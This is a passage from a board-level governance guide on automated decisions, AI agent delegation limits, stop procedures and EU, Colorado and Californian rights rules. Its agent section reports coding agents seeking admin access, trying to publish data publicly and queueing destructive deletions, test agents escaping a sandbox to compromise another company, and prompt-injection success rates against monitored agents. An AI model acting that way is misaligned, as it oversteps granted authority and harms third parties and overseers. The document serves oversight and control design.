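A company can start its register with the cases that nobody reviewed, before its lawyers have settled which legal test applies, because the laws differ mainly on cases that a manager considered. The register should also include decisions that a particular statute leaves out. Colorado's act excludes technology used for fraud prevention, but a fraud filter that freezes a customer's account can still leave them unable to pay the rent.

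Colorado also gives companies a practical reason to trace decisions. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company must describe in plain language the role that the technology played. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft, includes an example in which an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. For the applicant in 412th place, an honest description would be that the tool ranked her there and nobody opened her application. Directors anywhere could ask management to write such a description for each entry in the register.

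### How authority passes unnoticed

Suppliers can change how a customer makes decisions without any action by the customer. An update might add ranking to a product that previously only stored applications, or move a default threshold from 60 to 70. Colorado's act requires developers to notify customers of changes, including changes to default settings, that are likely to materially affect a tool's output. But the duty applies only to tools sold or configured for consequential decisions, and public release notes are enough if the developer tells each customer about them. The message may well go to an IT administrator who doesn't know that the threshold is used to reject people. Corporate Board Member recommends that boards ask what has changed in a system, rather than whether they once approved it.

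A supplier may also run the tool itself. If a staffing agency ranks candidates with its own software and sends an employer a shortlist of eight, the employer can truthfully report that it has no AI recruitment tools. The Colorado Department of Law acknowledged that the act does not explicitly address companies that rely on a vendor-run tool, and asked for comments on whether the agency or the employer should be responsible. Whatever the state decides, the employer's register should include the shortlist, because the employer never sees the candidates the software left out.

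Staff can also delegate decisions to tools that the company never approved. For example, a manager might paste 40 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for summaries, with the strongest candidates first. The summaries might be harmless, but the chatbot has also ranked the candidates. Colorado's act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, but not those that produce a ranking that materially influences the outcome. It exempts general chatbots only if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy prohibits that use. The company can't tell from a written ban whether staff obey it, and is more likely to find out by asking managers, without threat of punishment, how they got through their last large batch. It can also check how long the work took, since a manager who shortlisted 400 applicants in one afternoon probably used one of these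 tools.

Time limits can turn a recommendation into a decision. For example, an insurer's software might recommend refusing certain claims, with each refusal taking effect after 48 hours unless a claims handler objects. If the software recommends 500 refusals a day and the handlers have time to open only 200, the other 300 take effect unread. Management could still truthfully say that a handler can stop any refusal. The insurer could take back authority over these decisions, without changing the model, by holding unread claims in a queue until a handler reviews them.

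Organisations also change cut-offs, usually to save labour. The lender with the cut-off of 550 might raise it to 580 during a busy month and never lower it again. A cut-off can also tighten without anyone changing it. If managers always open the top 150 applications, the ranking rejects 350 of 500 applicants (70%) but 1,850 of 2,000 (92.5%). No change log will record this, because the rule is the same. One remedy is to limit delegated authority by the number of people affected as well as by the amount of money. For example, the human resources director might have to approve any hiring round in which more than 500 applications would go unread.

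### Questions for directors

| Question | Evidence in a sound answer | Signs of an evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did we refuse last year without anyone opening their case? | Counts from system logs for each kind of decision | A list of products, or "AI only supports our decisions" |
| What happens to a case if nobody acts on it? | The default for each decision, and how many cases ended that way last quarter | An account of what staff are able to do |
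| Who can change each cut-off, and when did it last move? | A name, a dated record, and the number of people affected before and after | "The model sets it" |
| How often do we accept someone whom a supplier's score marks as a poor risk? | The acceptance rate for low scores | "We consider many factors" |
| What have our suppliers changed since the last report? | The notices received, and who checked their effect on decisions | "The contract covers that" |
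| Can we see one rejected case, picked at random, from start to finish? | A dated trace that marks where the outcome stopped changing | A flowchart, or a demonstration with a sample case |

Many companies will not have these figures the first time a director asks. "We don't know yet" is a better answer than most of those in the right-hand column, as long as management names someone to find out and gives a date.

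## Setting limits on AI agents that act for the company

A credit-scoring tool produces a number, which the lender's staff and other systems may then use to refuse a loan. An AI agent can carry out the whole task. For example, an insurer's agent might settle a travel claim by reading it, asking the customer for a missing receipt, checking the policy, calculating the payment and sending the money. The decision register would list the settlement, but the insurer also has to control what the agent may do to reach it.

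### How an agent's authority differs from a scoring tool's

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses two terms that help describe an agent's authority. An agent's "action-space" is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is its freedom to choose how to reach a goal. An agent that plans its own research but can only read files has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that follows a fixed script but can pay out any sum has little autonomy and a large action-space, and could do far more damage with one mistake.

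Agents also hold credentials, the passwords and keys that let software log in to other systems. If the insurer gives its agent a claims manager's login, the agent can do everything the manager can, including things nobody intended it to do, such as changing a customer's bank details. The records would also list the agent's actions under the manager's name.

An agent takes many steps, so an early error can affect later ones. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little. Agents may also hand parts of a task to other agents, which can have wider permissions or conflicting goals. A customer-service agent might offer refunds to close complaints quickly, while an agent set up to protect revenue blocks those refunds.

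*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into rights over data, inferences, tools and actions. Companies could easily overlook inferences. The insurer might let its agent read a pharmacy receipt to check the amount, but forbid it to infer that the customer has a chronic illness.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out such discounts after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week and was still arguing with the airline in February, when an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had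 used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. A link to the correct page did not help the airline, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

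Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If 5,000 customers had lost the same amount, the damages would have exceeded C$3 million.

The Air Canada case was a small-claims case in British Columbia, and its reasoning does not bind other courts. Air Canada also made the case easier to decide by not producing the contract terms it relied on. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The tribunal awarded damages for inaccurate information given carelessly, so it did not have to decide whether an AI system can conclude a contract for a company. Still, a company that blames its AI agent for a bad payment or promise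 should not expect that argument to work better than it did for Air Canada.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The Air Canada chatbot only gave wrong information. An agent can also take an action that nobody asked for. The AI developer Anthropic describes three attempts by its coding agent, Claude Code, during work inside the company, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026):

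- Someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent reached for a role with full administrative control.
- An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

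An automated check stopped all three. Anthropic chose these examples to promote that check, so they can't show how often such incidents happen or how many the check misses. But the first two are easy to imagine in any office. In both, the agent had a legitimate task, and the way it tried to finish the task caused the trouble.

A more serious case came from a test. In 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, when agents left their test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed evaluations in which their models also reached real organisations. An insurer's claims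 agent works under very different conditions, so these cases are poor evidence of how likely it is to misbehave, but they show that an agent's mistakes can harm people who have no relationship with the company that runs it.

### What a written delegation should contain

If a manager tells a new claims handler to clear the backlog by Friday, the handler knows that this doesn't mean refusing everyone. An agent may not, so the insurer has to write down limits that it would leave unsaid for a person. Its delegation might look like this:

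| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle claims for delayed flights and lost luggage |
| Systems and data | Travel policies and claims; no medical files |
| Spending limits | £500 per claim and £20,000 per day |
| Volume limit | 200 claims per day |
| Prior approval | Every refusal, part payment or change of bank details |
| Sub-delegation | None, except to one named agent that looks up flight times |
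| Logging | Every instruction, action, hand-off and blocked attempt, in a log the agent cannot change |
| Owner | The head of travel claims, by name |
| Expiry | After three months, or when the model, tools or settings change |
| Stop procedure | The duty manager can stop the agent at any hour; 50 seconds in the last drill |

The insurer needs both a per-claim limit and a daily limit, because an agent that may pay £500 per claim could pay out £500,000 in a day by settling 1,000 claims. Spending limits don't cover refusals, so those need the approval rule.

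These terms offer little protection if they exist only as instructions to the agent. IMDA recommends building limits into the surrounding systems wherever possible, so that the agent cannot use a forbidden tool even if it tries. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, likewise propose enforcing limits "without relying on any individual agent's self-restraint". The insurer can check this by having the agent attempt a £501 payment in a test copy of the system. The payment system should refuse it.

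IMDA advises that an agent's authority should normally be non-transferable and last for a limited time or a single session. A person also shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. Under that rule, a claims handler who may approve £200 couldn't create an agent that approves £500.

The agent's owner should be a named person, as in the decision register. IMDA's guidance also lets a company tie an agent's identity to a department or a supervising agent, but a supervising agent would then need its own owner. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, observes that organisations routinely deploy these systems without a named accountable actor, a traceable record or a defined process for correcting errors.

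Permission should also lapse when the agent changes, since different models and settings can behave very differently. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how often attackers could trick agents into harmful actions by planting instructions in material they read. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access, and 5.83% of the time with an automatic reviewer turned on. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's own check. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and notes that OpenAI had since updated its reviewer. The two OpenAI figures are the more useful comparison for a board because only the settings differed. Permission that names a model but not its settings could cover either setup.

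### Singapore's framework and the companies in it

Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and called it the first in the world to give businesses comprehensive guidance on deploying agents responsibly (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). Data protection regulators in France, Britain and Spain have also published on agentic AI, according to Inside Global Tech.

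Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation, valid only for that run, that names the employee records the agent may use and caps expense claims and the total transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside these terms, and the company logs the blocked attempts.

Dayos, which sells business automation software, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The results gave three levels of authority:

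| Share of requests | Examples | The agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | None |

Access requests are probably not fully reversible, although Dayos considers everything in the first group to be. If the agent gives an employee access to the wrong folder, an engineer can remove the access two weeks later, but the employee will still know whatever they read in it. Decisions about people often have the same problem. The insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim in June, but the customer may have needed the money in March to get home.

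By default, the drug company MSD confines any agent built into a supplier's software to that supplier's product, so the agent can't act on MSD's data in other systems. This would help a company whose supplier adds an agent in a routine update.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how often the controls failed. The framework is also vague about the board's role, because it assigns permitted uses, data limits and escalation procedures to "key decision makers", a group that runs from board members down to department heads. A board that adopts it still has to decide which delegations to approve itself. For the insurer, a sensible rule would be to require board approval for any agent that can refuse, suspend or reduce a payment without human sign-off.

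### Why people cannot approve every step

A person can practically approve every action of an agent that takes five steps, but agents now work for much longer. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and projects on which Claude Code worked for several days. An agent that asked for permission every two minutes for 25 hours would make 750 requests, and it would have to wait whenever the approver was asleep.

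Coding agents offer the best data on how people respond to permission requests. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

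Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, and might have taken more care with their own projects. The experiment covered only clearly dangerous commands, so it can't show whether software would detect that an agent had misread a policy and refused a valid claim. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

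People who tire of approving an agent's requests often turn the requests off, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). After 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, which may be justified if the agent has performed well.

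An employee who clicks "don't ask again" gives the agent more authority without consulting the agent's owner, so the delegation should state who may waive an approval and for how long. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, needs new approval in each session before it edits files, although approval for a type of command can be permanent.

A company can also ask for fewer but more substantial approvals. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. They probably reject some plans because of taste rather than danger, but they do seem to read them. IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, with a short explanation of the risk. It also suggests that companies could require written reasons for the riskiest decisions.

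The insurer then has to provide enough staff to review the refusals its agent proposes. If the agent proposes 30 a day and each takes ten minutes to review, a claims handler needs five hours a day. If refusals rise to 90, the extra cases should wait for review. IMDA advises companies to block an action by default if the person who should approve it is unavailable.

### A stop procedure with a tested time

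OpenAI has published how quickly it can stop AI models in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects all the research jobs running the company's models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. The company set out its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, and 日本時事新聞 highlighted the 35-second limit in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

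The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. A faulty agent that sends two wrong refunds per second would send 70 more during those 35 seconds, but 43,200 if nobody noticed the fault for six hours. How quickly someone notices a problem therefore usually matters more than how quickly the switch works. A volume limit helps because it works even when nobody is watching. A cap of 200 refunds would halt this agent after 100 seconds.

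Hesitation can also delay a shutdown. CPO Magazine, in its coverage of OpenAI's safeguards, describes a rule that the process must shut down if an investigator can't establish within a set time that an alert is false. An insurer could adopt the same rule for its claims agent, so that a duty manager who is unsure at 3 a.m. doesn't have to justify stopping the agent.

A drill should measure the time from the order to stop the agent until its last action takes effect, including queued payments and tasks it has passed to other agents. The team should also confirm that the agent's credentials no longer work. At least one drill should take place at night or on a weekend, when the people who know the system are away.

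Stopping an agent can harm people who are waiting for money. If the insurer's agent handles 200 claims a day, somebody has to take over those claims when it stops. IMDA warns that employees may lose the skills to do a job by hand once agents do it routinely, so staff should settle some claims without the agent during drills. Once the agent has stopped, the owner should use the log to find the customers it treated wrongly and reopen their cases.

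### Questions for directors

| Question | Evidence in a sound answer | Signs of an evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents can pay, promise or refuse something in our name? | A list of agents with their permissions, named owners and expiry dates | "Our agents only assist staff" |
| What happens if an agent tries to exceed its limit? | A dated test in which another system blocked the attempt | "Its instructions forbid that" |
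| How many blocked attempts did we log last quarter? | A count, the most serious examples and what changed afterwards | "None", with no log to support it |
| What harm could an agent do without spending any money? | Limits on refusals, suspended accounts and messages to customers | An account of the spending limits |
| Who can turn off approval requests, and how many people have? | The rule, and a count from the system's settings | "A person approves everything" |
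| When did we last stop an agent, and how long did it take? | The date, the time until its last action took effect, and who took over the work | "We have a kill switch" |

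## Identifying systems that affect fundamental rights

A large insurer's decision register could list hundreds of systems, including some that only order the articles in a newsletter. The board needs to know which systems could cause somebody to lose a job, a home or a benefit. Ranking them by their cost to the company won't identify these systems, because an insurer that wrongly refuses 2,000 claims of £300 saves £600,000 unless the customers complain.

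### A screening procedure

Someone outside the team that runs a system can screen its register entry with four questions:

1. Whom does the decision affect? The answer should include people who never deal with the organisation, such as a claimant's children or the other holder of a joint account.
2. What can one person lose if the output is wrong? The answer should describe the worst realistic case, and how long it would take to put right.
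3. Which rights does that loss affect, and which rights does the system's use of data affect?
4. Can the person find out that a system was involved, learn the reason, and get the outcome changed before the harm is done?

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to assign shifts to 4,000 shop workers, based on expected sales and each worker's record of absence. If the software cuts a worker's hours from 30 to 18 a week, at £12.50 an hour, she loses £150 a week. Neither she nor her manager knows why her hours fell. Her absences may be due to a disability or a pregnancy, so the software could affect her right to equal treatment as well as her privacy and working conditions. The system needs a full assessment, even though the company lists it as "workforce planning" and nobody there would have called it a rights matter.

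A sensible rule is to fully assess any system that can cause a serious loss, or a moderate loss that people can't object to in time. The screener shouldn't average the effects across people, because convenient shifts for 3,990 workers don't help the ten who can no longer pay their rent.

The EU's AI Act has useful criteria for borderline cases. Before the European Commission adds a use to the Act's list of high-risk systems, it must consider whether people can realistically opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces Article 7, which contains the full criteria.

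The third question is the hardest for most companies, because they tend to think of privacy and discrimination and stop there. Other rights can matter as much:

| Right | How an AI system might affect it |
|---|---|
| Presumption of innocence | A fraud score leads officials to treat a claimant as guilty until she produces receipts |
| Effective remedy | A refused applicant can't appeal properly because nobody can tell her the reason |
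| Social protection | An office stops a family's benefits while it investigates an alert |
| Education | A reading test puts a child in a lower group because of her accent |
| Freedom of expression | A filter deletes a journalist's video of a police beating |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards childcare costs. It pays in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the account later. From 2013, the office used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

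Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the office did not tell them why an application had scored highly. The high score gave them a reason to look for faults in the file, without any way to judge whether the suspicion was fair.

If a parent couldn't prove that they had paid their small share of the childcare bill, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The office refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, and many never learned what they had supposedly done wrong.

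An early estimate put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and later counts were higher. Some lost their homes, jobs or marriages. The authorities took more than a thousand of these parents' children into care, though nobody has established how many removals the debts caused.

Several official bodies investigated:

- In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families whose allowance the office had stopped, and called for compensation.
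- In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality that it should have deleted, still covering about 1.4 million people in 2018. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021.
- In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised officials, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month.

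No board put the screening questions to the benefits office, so we can only infer what they would have revealed. Asking which facts about a person raised their score would very probably have exposed the use of nationality, because the office could have listed the model's indicators. But removing nationality from the model would not have helped a Dutch parent who owed €20,000 because of a missing receipt. Many families also came under suspicion in other ways, for example through investigations of whole childcare agencies.

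Asking what one parent could lose if the office was wrong is the question most likely to have exposed the wider scandal. An honest answer would have shown that a parent could have to repay a year's allowance over an unproven payment of a few hundred euros.

Even then, somebody would have had to act on the answer. In March 2017 one of the office's legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. A director who asked whether any employee had objected to the office's methods might have learned of the memo three years earlier.

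### Annex III of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use appears in Annex III. Boards that ask about decisions mostly need Annex III, which covers eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
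| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in electricity, water or road traffic |
| Education | Admissions, grading, detecting cheating in exams |
| Employment | Filtering applications, promotion, dismissal, monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance pricing, emergency dispatch |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence, predicting reoffending |
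| Migration and borders | Assessing asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote |

The list of uses within each area matters more than the area's name. "Essential services" includes life and health insurance but not car insurance. It also covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits or reclaim them. The Dutch model would probably fall under this entry today, although its defenders could argue that it only selected files for people to check.

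A provider can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) allows this exemption if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result.
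- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like a person's performance, reliability or finances. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, even if the supplier calls the ranking preparatory.

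Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the documents to national authorities on request. Article 6 doesn't require them to show customers the documents, so a deployer should ask for them in its contract.

A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on these duties and have far more paperwork than if it had bought a recruitment tool.

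The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2, 2026. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on May 19. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from them, so a company that disagrees with one of their examples should record its reasons.

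### When the duties apply

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By late October, only one of the standards had appeared, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a briefing updated that month.

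If a provider put a system on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. This also holds for identical copies sold later, so an employer could buy a CV tool in 2029 and have no high-risk duties because the supplier first sold the same version before the cutoff. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

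Suppliers update software so often that many older tools will probably lose this protection, but someone at the company has to notice when that happens. Data protection and discrimination law apply to both old and new systems.

### Deployers' duties under Article 26

Article 26 applies to everyone who uses a high-risk system at work. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

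They must also tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using one in the workplace. Public authorities may not use a system if they find it is missing from the EU database.

If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of a system may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. So an employer that discovers its CV-screening tool has unlawfully discriminated may have to report this immediately, not just adjust the tool's threshold. Management should decide in advance who makes that report.

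### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except for systems in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any company that scores people's credit or prices life or health insurance for them. Most private employers don't have to do one:

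| Deployer and use | Article 26 duties | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| A city council assesses benefit claims | Yes | Yes |
| A bank scores people who apply for loans | Yes | Yes |
| A furniture maker filters job applications | Yes | No |
| An insurer settles travel claims | No | No |

The assessment must contain six things:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
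- the groups of people whom it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints

The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to wait for approval, so a director shouldn't mistake notification for official clearance. Because the FRIA is done before the system is first used, it is a forecast. The deployer must update it if any of the six elements changes, and experience with real cases will usually change at least the description of the risks.

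The 2026 amendments make the FRIA easier to write. A deployer may now refer to its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data, or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA. This avoids describing the same system twice. The danger is that a company copies its privacy analysis and leaves out everything else.

The Act also requires the AI Office, part of the Commission, to produce a template questionnaire. The Office was still developing it in summer 2026, according to *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a guide by the software vendor Aona. Deployers don't need to wait for it, because Article 27 already lists what the assessment must contain.

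### How companies assess rights in practice

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. It conducted 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*.

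None of the providers or deployers in FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly examined data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. For example, according to the agency's press release for the study (FRA, 2025), providers of software that assesses how well children read often fail to consider its effect on the right to education. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) adds that organisations gave little thought to the presumption of innocence, access to remedies or a fair trial.

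Some interviewees disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk, and some believed that theirs fell under the Article 6(3) exemption. FRA worries that providers will interpret the exemption's term "preparatory" too broadly. In its example, software analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish which country she comes from. A provider could call this preparatory work, but if the software is wrong and no official corrects it, she may lose her right to asylum.

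Many providers relied on human oversight to reduce these risks, but reviewers may trust the output too much or miss mistakes. FRA concludes that organisations need other safeguards as well.

The agency conducted these interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025, before any of the assessment duties applied, and several interviewees were waiting for guidance. There were too few interviews to show how common each problem is across Europe. The findings still give a director good reason to ask which rights an assessment considered, because an experienced team could easily have looked only at privacy and bias.

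FRA also found uncertainty about what counts as AI. Some people read the Act's definition as excluding simple statistical methods such as logistic regression, which many credit scores use. A simple formula can discriminate as badly as a complicated model, so a company should screen both in the same way, whether or not its lawyers classify the formula as AI.

### The lists in Colorado and California

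Colorado's act covers decisions in seven areas, and the rules of California's privacy regulator cover five. Both overlap with Annex III, but each list has gaps that the others fill:

| Decision | EU Annex III | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Employees and the self-employed | Employees only | Employees and contractors |
| Consumer credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Life and health pricing | Underwriting, pricing and claims | Not listed |
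| Renting or buying a home | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health care | Public eligibility and emergency triage | Yes | Yes |
| Public benefits | Yes | Yes | No, because the rules cover businesses |
| Policing, asylum and courts | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

Using AI to choose tenants would be on the Colorado and Californian lists, but on the EU list only if the tool assesses creditworthiness. Using it to select self-employed couriers would be on the EU and Californian lists but not Colorado's. A company that operates in all three places could treat a decision as consequential everywhere if any list includes it. This costs more than following each law separately, but directors have only one list to check.

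The laws also differ on what people can find out. The Colorado General Assembly requires a notice before the technology influences a decision, and lets people correct wrong facts after an adverse outcome. A loan applicant could correct her recorded income, but the law doesn't require the lender to correct the score. Colorado's deployers must keep their compliance records for at least three years, compared with six months for logs under the AI Act, which is a short time for a company that wants to investigate old complaints.

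### Systems that nobody labels as a rights matter

Companies often classify systems by department, so security owns the fraud score and operations owns the rota. The legal lists leave out many of these systems, sometimes for good reasons. A bank that had to explain every fraud alert in detail would help criminals avoid the next one. But the person on the other end can still lose a great deal:

| System | What a person can lose | How the lists treat it |
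|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | Access to money, or a benefit | Annex III leaves financial fraud detection out of its credit entry; Colorado excludes fraud prevention |
| Identity check | Access to an account, an exam or work | Both leave out checks that only confirm who someone is |
| Shift scheduling | Pay, rest, or time with children | Annex III covers some of it; Colorado excludes routine scheduling |
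| Pricing | Affordable insurance, energy or food | Annex III lists life and health insurance; Colorado covers prices that seriously limit access in its seven areas |
| Content removal | Income, an audience, or evidence of a crime | Not in Annex III; Colorado excludes content moderation |

Even a small error rate in identity checks can matter. Suppose 5,000 couriers take a selfie each morning to prove who they are, and the software wrongly rejects one in a thousand. That is five wrong rejections a day, or about 1,800 a year. If the app suspends a courier after each rejection, the check determines who can work that day. The error rate may also differ between groups, which the company can find out only by measuring it for each group.

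One extra piece of data can change the legal position of shift-scheduling software. Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. The supermarket's software would probably fall outside the list if it used only expected sales, but it probably falls within it once it also considers each worker's absences. Colorado's exclusion doesn't extend to scheduling that materially influences pay, so software that cuts hours might be covered there too.

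Other laws may still apply to a system that isn't on these lists. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts and a way to complain. A register entry should therefore record which laws the company checked, because "not high-risk" describes a system's status only under the AI Act.

### Questions for directors

| Question | Evidence in a sound answer | Signs of an evasive answer |
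|---|---|---|
| What is the worst thing this system could do to one person if it were wrong? | A concrete case, with the loss and the time needed to correct it | "Medium impact" |
| Which facts about a person change their score? | A full list, with a check for facts that stand in for origin, sex or health | "It doesn't use protected characteristics" |
| Which rights did we consider besides privacy and equal treatment? | Named rights, with reasons for ruling any out | The data protection assessment under a new title |
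| Which suppliers claim the Article 6(3) exemption? | Their written reasoning, and our own view on whether the system profiles people | "The supplier says it's low-risk" |
| Which systems have we left out because they are old or because no law lists them? | The list, the screening results, and who watches for design changes | "We comply with all applicable laws" |
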